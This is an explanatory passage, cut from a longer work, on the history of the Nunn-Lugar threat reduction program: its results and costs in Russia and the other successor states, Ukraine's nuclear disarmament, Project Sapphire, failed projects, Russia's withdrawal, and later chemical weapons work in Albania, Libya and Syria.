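Without an agreement, the Pentagon had to work through the Moscow science center that paid former weapons scientists. The center was not set up for large construction contracts, and Russian ministries had to approve every project. But it could pay scientists at institutes that would not deal with the Pentagon directly. Joint research also brought American scientists into laboratories that might otherwise have stayed closed, although their hosts did not show them everything.

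The best evidence that such payments worked is a survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005 as *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference. The survey measured what people said they would consider, not what they did, and scientists who won Western grants may also have had better prospects at home. Still, the result suggests that the grants influenced the scientists they were aimed at.

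Money meant for former weapons scientists did not always reach them. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined a similar program run by the Department of Energy and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some were too young to have worked for the Soviet Union. Paying them may have helped Russian science, but it did little to keep weapons knowledge from spreading.

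### The dispute over American-funded laboratories

The biological work later moved well beyond Russia. By fiscal 2016 it made up nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon's request for the program, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most of it had little to do with old weapons plants. The United States was helping laboratories in many countries, including several in former Soviet republics such as Georgia and Ukraine, store germs safely and detect outbreaks early.

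Russia accused the United States of using these laboratories to develop biological weapons. In 2018 its defense ministry said the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia, might have tested deadly substances on people under cover of medical research. Georgia and the United States denied this, and Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the center.

The accusations intensified after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian officials said captured documents showed a secret American weapons program there. The Pentagon replied that over two decades it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites, all for peaceful purposes. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

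Russia then used the treaty's procedures. The treaty's members met in Geneva that August and September but did not agree on a conclusion. In November Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

Russia's evidence was weak. It showed that the laboratories held dangerous germs and that the Pentagon had given them money, but neither fact was a secret, and a laboratory that diagnoses anthrax needs samples of anthrax. The accusation was still hard to disprove, because the treaty had no inspectors who could routinely check the laboratories. The lack of inspectors had also made it hard for the United States to confirm its suspicions about the Soviet program, which turned out to be right.

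## What did the nuclear work achieve, and how much was due to the aid?

The nuclear results are easier to count than the biological ones. The Pentagon kept a scorecard of the weapons it had helped to eliminate, and the last one from the years of work in Russia shows the totals as of May 31, 2013, less than three weeks before the umbrella agreement expired. The figures below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022), except those in the last column, which are the number eliminated divided by the starting stock.

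### Reading the scorecard

| | Starting stock, about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Share of 2018 target | Share of starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 82% | 57% |
| Land-based missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 72% | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 76% | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 55% | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 100% | 67% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 100% | 100% |
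| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 93% | 74% |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 728 | 492 | 80% | 68% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 83% | 69% |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes | 194 | 194 | 100% | 100% |

Each target was the number that the program planned to help eliminate by 2018, so 100 percent means only that the program finished its plan. It helped eliminate all 155 bombers it had planned to, but the successor states had started with 233. The 7,616 deactivated warheads were 82 percent of the target and 57 percent of the starting stock. Reaching the target of 9,265 would still have left about 4,000 warheads, because Russia meant to stay a nuclear power.

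The size of the starting stock is uncertain. The January 1992 figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies add up to 10,758 strategic warheads, and the scorecard's 7,616 is 71 percent of that. The scorecard omits the thousands of tactical weapons that caused such alarm in 1991.

"Deactivated" also does not mean destroyed. The warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine went to Russia, and so did some of Ukraine's missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is wrong to write that the program destroyed all the missiles and warheads in those countries.

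For three other items, the scorecard gives a target but no starting stock. The program had paid for 616 of a planned 829 train shipments of warheads, improved security at all 24 of the warhead storage sites in its plan, and secured 47 of 82 biological laboratories. Work at the warhead sites had been held up by the deadlock over access described earlier, but Bush and Putin later agreed to speed it up, and the Pentagon and the Energy Department finished installing their improvements by the end of 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Energy Department's share included 39 navy warhead sites and 25 sites at missile bases. It also improved security at sites holding well over half of Russia's 600 metric tons of weapons-usable material, up from 38 percent early in 2003.

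### What it cost

The program spent $8.79 billion in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus between 1991 and 2012, according to American official records cited by Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015). Russia's foreign ministry put Russia's share at about $5 billion (von Twickel, 2012).

Larger totals include the Energy and State Department programs. By that count, Congress had provided more than $13 billion by 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Russia to Go It Alone on Nuke Disarmament* (Shuster, 2012) gives a billion dollars a year for 20 years, which is about right for the later years but much too high for the 1990s. None of these figures includes the American purchase of uranium from Russian warheads, which was a commercial deal outside the program.

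Destroying missiles, bombers and submarines took only a little over a quarter of the $8.79 billion, although supporters cite these results most often. Congress provided about $1.77 billion for this work in Russia, $594 million in Ukraine, $65 million in Kazakhstan and $3 million in Belarus.

### Why Ukraine gave up its weapons

Supporters also credit the program with persuading three countries to give up nuclear weapons. Nunn and Lugar write in their foreword to Harahan that the program "facilitated the arrangements." The Congressional Research Service says that promises of aid helped win the three countries' agreement, but its source is a 1995 publication by the Pentagon, which ran the program.

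The order of events in Ukraine suggests a smaller role for the aid. *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) includes a discussion of Ukraine's decision with Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a detailed history of it, *Inheriting the Bomb*. At the end of 1991 Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons. By May 1992, when American aid had hardly begun, all the tactical ones, more than half of the total, had gone to Russia. President Leonid Kravchuk had suspended the transfers in February, and Russian officials warned that they might destroy the remaining weapons where they were. Ukraine's defense ministry, still under strong Russian influence, then resumed the shipments without the civilian leadership's consent.

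That left about 1,900 strategic warheads. Ukraine's parliament had promised in July 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. The Chornobyl reactor accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and politicians saw the promise as a way to leave the Soviet Union and gain international recognition. In May 1992 Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which committed it to START and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to have nuclear weapons.

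Ukraine then hesitated, even though the United States had promised it $175 million to help with dismantling. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*, the government took over the administration of the nuclear forces and claimed to own the warheads. In April 1993, 162 Ukrainian politicians signed a list of 13 conditions for ratifying START. Parliament approved the treaty that November, but attached so many conditions that the United States and Russia both refused to accept the vote.

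The promise of aid was not enough because it dealt with only one of Ukraine's concerns. Steven Pifer, who took part in the talks as an American diplomat, recalls four. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled all of them in what they called the Trilateral Statement:

- Ukraine wanted something to replace the security that the weapons gave it. Russia, Britain and the United States would offer assurances once it joined the NPT.
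- The uranium in the warheads was worth money. Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel made from an equivalent amount of uranium, less the cost of converting it.
- Destroying the missiles, silos and bombers would be expensive. The Nunn-Lugar program would pay.
- The two countries had to agree on where to dismantle the warheads. They would go to Russia.

Aid was still an important part of the bargain, since Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast and the government could hardly have paid for the demolition itself. But the warheads could be removed without any demolition. At Pervomaysk, the rocket army had sent away more than half of its warheads before most of the American machinery arrived. The promise of aid probably did more than the machinery to get the warheads out, though the machinery was needed to destroy the silos.

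### What Ukraine could have kept

Ukraine's alternatives to the bargain were poor. Only Russia's president had the equipment and codes to order a launch. Kravchuk asked Ukrainian specialists to build a "blocking button" to stop launches, but this proved impossible. Instead, he and General Mikhtyuk shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk's veto therefore depended entirely on the general's loyalty.

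Ukraine had possession of the warheads. Budjeryn originally wrote that Moscow still ran the three central storage sites in Ukraine. Pifer objected that Ukrainian officials had told him in 1993 that Moscow did not, and that retired Russian officers had later confirmed this. Budjeryn now agrees, based on a memoir by a former divisional commander at Pervomaysk. Ukraine therefore had more control over the weapons than people often say. It could have refused to hand them over, and perhaps in time could have found a way to use them.

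Keeping the weapons in working order would have been harder. Ukraine's factories had produced 70 percent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, but the country could not enrich uranium or extract plutonium, so it could not replace the warheads as they aged. Its plans for an enrichment plant got no further than a feasibility study. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed a second START treaty, which moved away from missiles with several warheads. Those missiles were the Ukrainian factories' main product, and Polina Sinovets, one of Budjeryn's reviewers, thinks the treaty removed an important reason for keeping the weapons.

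Ukraine would also have lost its new friends if it had refused. Pifer's list of losses includes American and European aid, a partnership with NATO, and Western support for loans from the International Monetary Fund. Nunn-Lugar money was a small part of what Ukraine stood to lose. Budjeryn explains Ukraine's decision mainly by the NPT, which made no provision for a temporary nuclear power. As The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* summarizes her argument, the treaty was too comprehensive for a new state to challenge under such diplomatic pressure.

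Ukraine's desire for recognition and fear of isolation made it very likely to disarm eventually, while the fuel, assurances and aid affected the timing and terms. Without the aid, Ukraine would probably still have given up the warheads, but later, and dozens of empty silos might have stayed in the ground for years.

### The Budapest Memorandum and the second thoughts

On December 5, 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the NPT and received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. In the Budapest Memorandum, the three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to defend Ukraine, and the memorandum did not specify what would happen if one of them broke its word. American officials had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" could have implied a military commitment like the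 one to NATO allies.

Russia broke the promise in 2014, when it seized Crimea and stirred up fighting in eastern Ukraine, and again in February 2022 with a full-scale invasion. Many Ukrainians now think their country made a mistake. Robin Möser, another reviewer, calls the memorandum a "profoundly useless document" and points to polls that show support for nuclear weapons.

NTI's *Risky Business* reports that some people say Putin would never have dared to invade a nuclear-armed Ukraine, while others reply that the weapons were never Ukraine's to give up. Sinovets adds that Russia's own arsenal helped keep Western troops out of the war, which makes nuclear weapons look more useful than supporters of nonproliferation would like.

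But Budjeryn argues that if Ukraine had kept part of the arsenal in 1994, it would have developed into a different country from the Ukraine of 2022. It would have been poorer and more isolated, and would have had to withstand years of Russian and American pressure before it had a working deterrent. Budjeryn also found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war. The loudest advocate of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States. Pifer concedes that if Ukrainian leaders had seriously expected an invasion, the outcome could well have been different.

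This reassessment gives little reason to fault the aid itself. The United States paid for the demolition as promised, while Russia broke its promise on security. But both promises were part of the same bargain, and a government considering a similar offer today would notice that the recipient had no way to enforce the one that was broken.

### Belarus, Kazakhstan and Project Sapphire

Belarus and Kazakhstan hesitated less than Ukraine. Möser highlights Budjeryn's finding that each country's attitude to the weapons depended heavily on its relations with Russia, which were worst for Ukraine. The spending fits this only loosely. Ukraine received by far the most money for eliminating weapons, but it also had the most silos to destroy. Belarus had 81 mobile missiles that Russia could just take back. The $3 million Belarus received for eliminating weapons can hardly have bought its consent, although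 it also received other Nunn-Lugar aid.

The aid made a much clearer difference to a store of uranium in Kazakhstan. The Ulba metallurgical plant, in the eastern city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from making fuel for Soviet submarines. It was enough for about two dozen bombs, and it was poorly protected. Kazakhstan's government told American diplomats about the uranium in 1993 and wanted to get rid of it. American officials worried that Iran might try to buy it.

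An American specialist visited the plant early in 1994 and confirmed that the material was weapons grade. That October, in a secret operation called Project Sapphire, a team of about 30 Americans flew in and spent several weeks repacking the uranium into containers safe for transport. In November, Air Force cargo planes carried it to the United States, and trucks took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for storage and eventual conversion into reactor fuel. The US government announced the operation only after the uranium had arrived, and compensated Kazakhstan for the uranium.

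No treaty required Kazakhstan to send this uranium to the United States. It might have gone to Russia instead, or stayed at Ulba under international inspection, but neither was happening when the Americans arrived. The result was easy to verify because the Americans packed the uranium themselves and took it home. Sapphire is not on the scorecard, and by weight it removed only a thousandth as much material as Russia had, but it is the strongest example of a danger that probably would have lasted much longer without American help.

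### Would Russia have cut its forces anyway?

The Soviet Union agreed to cut its strategic forces when it signed START in July 1991, before the program began. Dvorkin writes that the program destroyed only missiles that were close to the end of their service lives, even after Russia had extended them. He is answering Russians who say that the Americans used the program to disarm their country, and his argument is a good one. It also implies that Russia would have retired most of these missiles without American money.

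But retiring a missile is cheaper than destroying it. An old submarine at a pier may never go to sea again, but it still has a reactor, and under START its launch tubes counted toward Russia's limits until someone cut them out. A liquid-fuel missile contains tons of poisonous propellant. Dvorkin also says that Russia had very little money for this work in the 1990s. Without aid, it would probably have missed treaty deadlines or left more weapons to decay, and the United States would have been less sure that the old weapons could not return to service.

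The program also paid for plants that outlasted it. Dvorkin describes one at Surovatikha, east of Moscow, for cutting up liquid-fuel missiles, and another at Pibanshur, in the Urals region, for solid-fuel missiles and mobile launchers. In 2015 he believed the Surovatikha equipment was still working. When the umbrella agreement expired in 2013, Russia took over the cost of dismantling its missiles and bombers. It could evidently afford to by then, so the aid in the program's later years is harder to justify than the aid in 1995.

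The work to secure warheads and fissile material, where no treaty applied, probably owed more to American money than the missile dismantling did. START did not require Russia to put better fences around its warhead depots or alarms on its plutonium stores. Nor would the material have become safe with age, since plutonium and highly enriched uranium remain usable in weapons for thousands of years. The benefit of this work is harder to prove, however, because nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without it. Nunn and Lugar acknowledge in their foreword that it is impossible to determine what tragedies the program may have prevented.

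### Two failures that cost almost $200 million

The program's worst failure began with a Russian request in 1993. Russia was draining a toxic fuel called heptyl from the missiles it was scrapping. Its officials told the Pentagon that their storage tanks were full and that Russia's commercial space program could not use the fuel. The Pentagon agreed to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to dispose of it.

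In January 2002, when the plant was almost complete and the Americans were ready to test it, the Russian space agency told them hardly any heptyl was left. Nearly all of it had gone to the commercial space program. The plant had cost about $95 million. A year later the Pentagon decided to take it apart and salvage what it could.

The second project was a plant for destroying the solid-fuel motors of scrapped missiles. Local people objected to the first site, at Perm, on environmental grounds. In 1998 the project moved to Votkinsk, where people also protested. The Pentagon kept designing the plant, hoping the regional government would grant the land permit anyway. In July 2002 Russian officials said the land would be available by September, but in January 2003 they wrote that the region had refused. The Pentagon had spent almost $100 million on the plant, and construction never began.

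GAO examined both cases in 2005 and found that the agreements behind them were weak. The heptyl agreement did not require Russia to supply any heptyl or to let Americans look inside the storage tanks. The Votkinsk agreement did not make Russia responsible for getting the land. Pentagon officials had assumed Russia would do these things, and they did not list the land permit as a risk until April 2002, four years after the protests at Votkinsk began. Although the program elsewhere paid contractors one small step at a time, officials had also signed a single contract to design and build the whole plant, which gave them no natural point at which to stop.

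The Pentagon's own organization was partly at fault. The office that was supposed to monitor costs and schedules had several key posts vacant from 1998 to 2003. The policy office, whose job was to negotiate agreements, ran the projects instead. Its director admitted that the staff were not qualified to run them.

Russia's divided bureaucracy probably made the work harder. Several ministries shared each project. Officials drafted a plan to put one body in charge of each, but it failed because no ministry wanted to lose a source of money. Dvorkin contrasts this with Ukraine, where one deputy defense minister handled everything from customs to the choice of contractors. He calls the Ukrainian process virtually flawless, which is too generous, given the machinery that sat in Ukrainian ports.

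The Pentagon filled the vacant posts in July 2003 and changed how it ran projects. It split each project into phases, and a senior official had to approve each move to the next phase. Written plans now stated what each government had to do, and either side could stop work if the other did not do it. The Pentagon used this power in 2004, when it halted new construction at the Shchuch'ye chemical weapons plant for about three months until Russia dropped demands for unnecessary changes to a boiler house. In 2003 it had also pulled out early from a project to dispose of Ukraine's SS-24 missile fuel, because the method Ukraine wanted looked too risky.

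GAO interviewed 30 Pentagon officials, and 24 of them thought the new system had improved the work. They were judging their own program, but the two decisions to stop suggest that they were right. However, GAO also found that the Pentagon had not formally reviewed any of its 77 completed projects to see what had worked, although GAO had recommended such reviews in 2001.

The two failures cost about 4 percent of the money that Congress had authorized by 2005. They wasted that money but did not leave more weapons in service, because the heptyl came from missiles that Russia was already scrapping. The episode also gives a little evidence of what Russia would have done without aid, since Russia had a use for the fuel and would have dealt with most of it without an American plant.

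### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

Some members of Congress argued throughout the program that Russia should pay for its own disarmament. They worried that if the United States paid to scrap old missiles, Moscow could use the savings to build new ones. Malcolm Wallop had raised this concern in 1991, and the objections that the Congressional Research Service reviewed in 2003 still included doubts about how much Russia was paying. According to Dvorkin, Republicans made the same case during George W. Bush's first term, saying that Russia was modernizing its arsenal and could afford to destroy its own surplus. Congress cut the program's funding in 2002 but restored it, he writes, after Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler, two former White House officials, warned in a report that Russian weapons could reach terrorists or hostile states.

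The aid freed money for Russia only to the extent that Russia would otherwise have paid for the same work. If Moscow would have spent $50 million dismantling some submarines and Washington paid instead, Moscow had $50 million for something else, but if it would have left the submarines to rust, the aid freed nothing. Critics who say that the aid paid for new missiles therefore have to assume that Russia would have done the work itself, in which case the danger was less urgent than the program's supporters claimed. Supporters who say that Russia would have honored its treaties anyway have to accept that some of the aid probably did free money.

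For the 1990s, the evidence favors the supporters. Russia was failing to pay its weapons designers, and in 1998 it said it could not pay its half of the cost of the Mayak storage facility. Without the aid, Russia would probably not have found the money for new fences or for cutting up submarines. Much of the aid also came as equipment and contractors' work, which Russia could not spend on missiles. The total was modest, at $5 billion over 20 years, or $250 million a year, and it could have freed Russian money for other uses only where it replaced Russia's own spending.

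The objection became stronger as Russia grew richer. By 2005 Russia was spending almost $400 million a year on destroying chemical weapons, so it could have paid for more of the nuclear work. Some of the later aid probably saved Moscow money, and nobody can say whether that money went to new missiles, pensions or something else.

Even then, stopping the aid would not necessarily have made Russia pay for the work itself. It might have bought the new missiles anyway and postponed the fences, because a government short of money tends to fund the forces it plans to keep before it deals with its surplus. The United States would then have faced the same new missiles and less secure old warheads. This argument is strongest for guards, locks and fissile material, where a delay could have let a thief in. It is weaker for dismantling an old missile that had already lost its warhead, since the missile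 would mainly have gone on rusting in the meantime.

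## Why did Russia end the arrangement, and where else has it been used?

Russia left the program in two steps. In June 2013 it let the umbrella agreement expire and withdrew its Defense Ministry from the work. In December 2014 it stopped most of the nuclear security projects that had continued under a narrower agreement. It took the first step mostly because of money and the terms of the old agreement, and the second mostly because of the conflict over Ukraine.

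### The refusal of October 2012

Russia had nearly left in 2006, when the agreement came up for its second renewal. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, who had dealt with the program at the Russian Defense Ministry, describes the argument in *Уроки программы Нанна–Лугара и глобального партнерства* ("Lessons of the Nunn-Lugar Program and the Global Partnership"), an essay he wrote soon after the break. The United States would not change the terms that Russia disliked, and some senior officers wanted to end the program at once. But it had many supporters in the Defense and Foreign Ministries and in Rosatom, the successor to the atomic ministry. They saw it as a reliable way to solve everyday nuclear problems, and Russia renewed on American terms.

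In July 2012 the Obama administration opened talks on a third renewal. After visiting Moscow in August, Senator Lugar told reporters that the American draft was virtually identical to the existing agreement, according to Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain*. He thought Russia might object because the draft did nothing about liability.

On October 10 the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Russia would not extend the agreement. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the same day that the Americans already knew this, and his ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework." Lugar replied that the officials he had met wanted to amend the program, not end it. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, an American official told *Kommersant* that Washington was ready to negotiate a less one-sided agreement, perhaps with shared costs. But the official said there was no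 time to draft one before the old one expired. The two sides did produce a replacement in eight months, though it was much smaller.

### What Russian officials objected to

Ryabkov mainly argued that Russia's finances had improved. He told the Interfax news agency that the country now wanted "normal, peer-to-peer collaboration," von Twickel reported. Vladimir Orlov, head of the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, told *Kommersant* that the program had been especially useful when the Russian budget barely covered basic nuclear security. He said the Defense Ministry and Rosatom lost interest as Russian funding grew. Ministries that stood to lose projects had helped save the agreement in 1999 and 2006, but by 2012 they had little reason to do so again.

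Buzhinsky estimated that taking over the program's work would cost Russia $300 million to $400 million a year for some time, and that it might have to rearrange its defense budget. Russia was spending about that much on chemical weapons alone in 2005.

The terms had annoyed Russian leaders from the beginning, especially the Americans' immunity and their exemption from taxes and customs. Buzhinsky calls the liability clause the most odious, because it protected American contractors even if they caused an accident on purpose. Russia had asked for a change at each renewal.

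He also complains that about 40 percent of the money went to American contractors and consultants, and says that by official Russian figures only $4.5 billion of $9 billion reached Russia. The second comparison is probably mistaken, because the total in American records covers all four nuclear successor states, so much of the "missing" money must have gone to the other three. Some of the money paid to American contractors also stayed in the region, since they hired local firms for most of the labor.

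Secrecy was a more serious objection. Defense Ministry officials said that without the program the United States would never have learned so much about Russia's Northern Fleet and how it stored nuclear warheads. Buzhinsky thinks they exaggerated, because American inspectors reached only the perimeter of secret sites. He slightly understates the access, since the navy had let the U.S. Energy Department improve security inside some of its bunkers. Whatever the risk, Russia had less to gain by accepting it in 2012 than in 1995, when thieves were stealing the navy's submarine fuel.

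Buzhinsky thought Russia should leave even if Washington had met all these complaints, because a country of Russia's standing could not go on receiving American aid. If many officials felt this way, a better liability clause would not have been enough, because the whole agreement treated Russia as a country that needed help.

Relations were also getting worse. Russia had just expelled the U.S. Agency for International Development, and President Putin was objecting to American plans for missile interceptors in Eastern Europe.

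### The smaller agreement of June 2013

Russia's ambassador, Sergei Kislyak, and Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department signed the replacement in Washington on June 14, 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. They added a protocol to an existing agreement instead of writing a new umbrella agreement. European donors already used the existing one, the 2003 Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Program in the Russian Federation (MNEPR), for nuclear cleanup and security projects in Russia.

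The protocol addressed the complaint about deliberate harm but kept most of the Americans' protection. According to Inside Defense, Americans working in Russia would be immune unless Russia believed they had caused an accident with intent to injure people or do damage. If it did, the governments would have 90 days to reach an understanding, and if they failed, Russia could begin legal proceedings (Horner and Collina, *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*). Russia had already won this narrow concession in the 1998 plutonium agreement.

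A companion agreement dealt with secret sites. Where Russian law restricted access, the two sides would work out "flexible" procedures that did not require Americans to be there. Buzhinsky took this to mean that the United States had given up compulsory inspections. The Pentagon had already accepted photographs from warhead depots since the late 1990s, and the clause turned that exception into a general rule.

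The biggest change was in who took part on the Russian side. The agreement named Rosatom, the nuclear safety regulator and the customs service. It left out the Defense Ministry, which had handled missiles and warheads, and the industry ministry, which had handled chemical weapons. Russia would finish the work on those weapons at its own expense. The U.S. State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013) lists the remaining joint work, including securing nuclear material, converting research reactors to less dangerous fuel, and dismantling submarines.

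Biological work was missing too. Buzhinsky thought it was urgent because he considered a biological terrorist attack much more likely than a nuclear one. But he approved of leaving it out, because the two countries disagreed about biology even more than about nuclear matters. He wrote that the Americans wanted inspectors in Russian laboratories but would not open their own in return.

The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presented the agreement as a continuation of a long partnership. Thomas Moore, who had worked for Lugar, told Horner and Collina that the joint effort "was going to end sometime, and now it has." A Republican congressional aide said the programs being dropped were largely complete, at least as far as Russia would ever allow. The work on warhead storage sites was largely complete, but the program had helped eliminate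 only a little over half of the mobile missile launchers it had planned to.

### Crimea and the end of the nuclear work

The new arrangement lasted eighteen months. Russia seized Crimea early in 2014, and in April the United States suspended nuclear cooperation. The Energy Department canceled visits between American and Russian scientists, and Rosatom later cited the cancellations when it blamed Washington for the break.

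The House passed a defense bill for fiscal 2015 that would have barred spending on threat reduction in Russia until the administration certified that Russian forces had left Ukraine and that Russia was complying with two arms control treaties. The final law dropped this requirement and directed the Energy Department to finish its main security work in Russia by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) describes the law as stricter, ending the program's work in Russia after fiscal 2015 unless Congress expressly authorized more.

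Whichever reading is right, Congress provided no new money for nuclear security in Russia in December 2014, although the Energy Department had asked for $92.3 million. It left the department some unspent funds that could have paid for work if relations improved. The defense bill for the following year barred new contracts with Russia and other assistance to it, unless the Secretary of Energy found that a waiver was in the national interest.

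Russia ended its part in the same month. At a meeting in a Moscow hotel, Russian officials told their American counterparts that they would accept no more help in protecting Russia's largest stocks of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The *Boston Globe* revealed the meeting in January. The Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015) reproduces part of the *Globe*'s report, which describes a three-page agreement signed on December 16.

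The decision closed Rosatom's facilities to the Americans. It left upgrades unfinished at eight sites with weapons-usable material and ended American help in maintaining earlier upgrades, according to Arms Control Today (2015). The United States also stopped paying for radiation detectors at Russian ports, airports and border crossings. A few projects continued for a time, such as bringing Russian-made uranium back from other countries and security work at some sites outside Rosatom.

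The Energy Department said Russia would pay for the remaining upgrades itself. Gottemoeller still worried about upkeep, because fences and cameras are useful only if they are maintained.

Both governments afterwards said they were willing to resume. Rosatom's condition was "equality, mutual benefit and respect." By 2016 Putin's conditions were much broader and did not concern nuclear security. According to Hecker (2016), the United States would have to reduce NATO's military presence in countries that had joined since 2000, repeal a law that punished certain Russian officials, and compensate Russia for sanctions.

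In October 2016 Russia also canceled the agreement on converting research reactors. It said the work was largely done and cited the American suspension of April 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016). The 2013 protocol was still formally in force, but it covered almost nothing by then. In October 2025 Putin withdrew from the agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium, which Russia had suspended nine years earlier (Aris, *Russia withdraws from Cold War plutonium disposal pact with US*, 2025).

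### Changed need or hostility?

Bad relations alone had not ended the program earlier, when Russia wanted the help. Russia agreed to the first extension in June 1999, just after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks over Moscow's furious objections. In August 2008 Russia fought a war with Georgia, an American partner, but the Pentagon and the Energy Department still finished their work at the warhead sites by the end of that year.

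By 2013 Russia wanted much less American help. Hostility was probably not the main reason for this first cutback, because Russia signed a new agreement that kept American specialists working at Rosatom's sites. It dropped the work that it could pay for itself and that exposed the most military secrets. The American draft made this outcome more likely because it offered the 1992 terms, which Russia had objected to since 1999.

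The second step was different because Russia had negotiated the 2013 terms itself, so it could not easily call them a relic of the 1990s. Russia was also poorer at the end of 2014 than in mid-2013, because of sanctions and a collapse in oil prices, and work was unfinished at eight sites. The main change was the conflict over Ukraine. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that it had become politically impossible in Russia to admit to needing American help.

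Russia's recovered finances still mattered in 2014 because they made it easier to refuse American help. In 1994, unpaid guards would have given Moscow a much stronger reason to tolerate American involvement. Washington was also partly responsible. It had suspended cooperation first, and William Tobey, in a statement for the Belfer Center, criticized it for failing to anticipate and prevent Moscow's decision.

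### Fifty million dollars for other countries

In 2002, while the program was still operating in Russia, Lugar proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of the program's money on urgent proliferation threats outside the former Soviet Union. The Senate agreed and President George W. Bush supported the idea, but the House objected and negotiators removed it from the final defense bill.

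Bush asked again the next year. Many House members still objected, and the compromise allowed the $50 million only for short projects. Congress removed that limit for fiscal 2008 and added $10 million. It also suggested new work in Asia and the Middle East, including helping North Korea disarm if it ever agreed. Congress later let the Pentagon accept other countries' money for the program. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much on the program outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

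### Albania, Libya and Syria

Albania was the first new recipient. In 2004 it asked for help with a forgotten stock of chemical weapons from its communist period, about 16 metric tons, most of it mustard agent. Russia had about 2,500 times as much. The United States paid to destroy the Albanian stock, and the work ended in 2007. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says Albania was the first nation to eliminate all its chemical weapons. Albania's government wanted the weapons gone, had no military use for them and lacked the money and equipment to destroy them. Most of the difficulties the program had in Russia did not arise in Albania.

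Libya's government changed partway through the work. Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his chemical weapons, and Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. Destruction of the mustard agent had only recently begun when the revolt against him stopped it in February 2011. After his fall, forces aligned with the United States secured the stocks, and the new government then agreed to finish the work with the treaty's inspectors. Between the two governments, the Americans had nobody to sign an agreement with, and the weapons' safety depended on which armed group reached them.

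Syria was the hardest case, because its government was fighting a civil war and using the weapons. The United States had been preparing in case President Bashar al-Assad lost control of them, but American officials thought seizing them would probably require ground troops. The program therefore helped Syria's neighbors strengthen their border controls.

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, then helped negotiate a deal to avoid them. In September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its stockpile of about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons. American and Russian diplomats planned the disarmament together, three months after the Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia had lapsed.

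Nobody wanted to build a destruction plant in a war zone, so the United States asked Albania to take the chemicals. The Albanian government refused after street protests. Syrian forces moved the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away. The Americans had fitted a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, with equipment that neutralized the agents by mixing them with hot water and other chemicals. While the ship was in the Mediterranean in the summer of 2014, its crew destroyed about 600 tons of the most dangerous material. Plants in several countries destroyed the rest.

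This removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, but not all of it. In 2017 international investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin again that April, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. As with Russia's chemical weapons, outsiders could destroy only the weapons that the government had declared.

### The need for consent

The Congressional Research Service points out that these programs are not designed for uncooperative countries, because they need the host country's agreement. Albania agreed freely, while Assad agreed under threat of attack and pressure from his ally. Syria shows that a recipient does not have to be friendly or trustworthy, as long as it has decided that keeping the weapons is worse than letting someone take them away. That decision was enough to get the declared chemicals out of Syria, but the government's declaration was still not honest.

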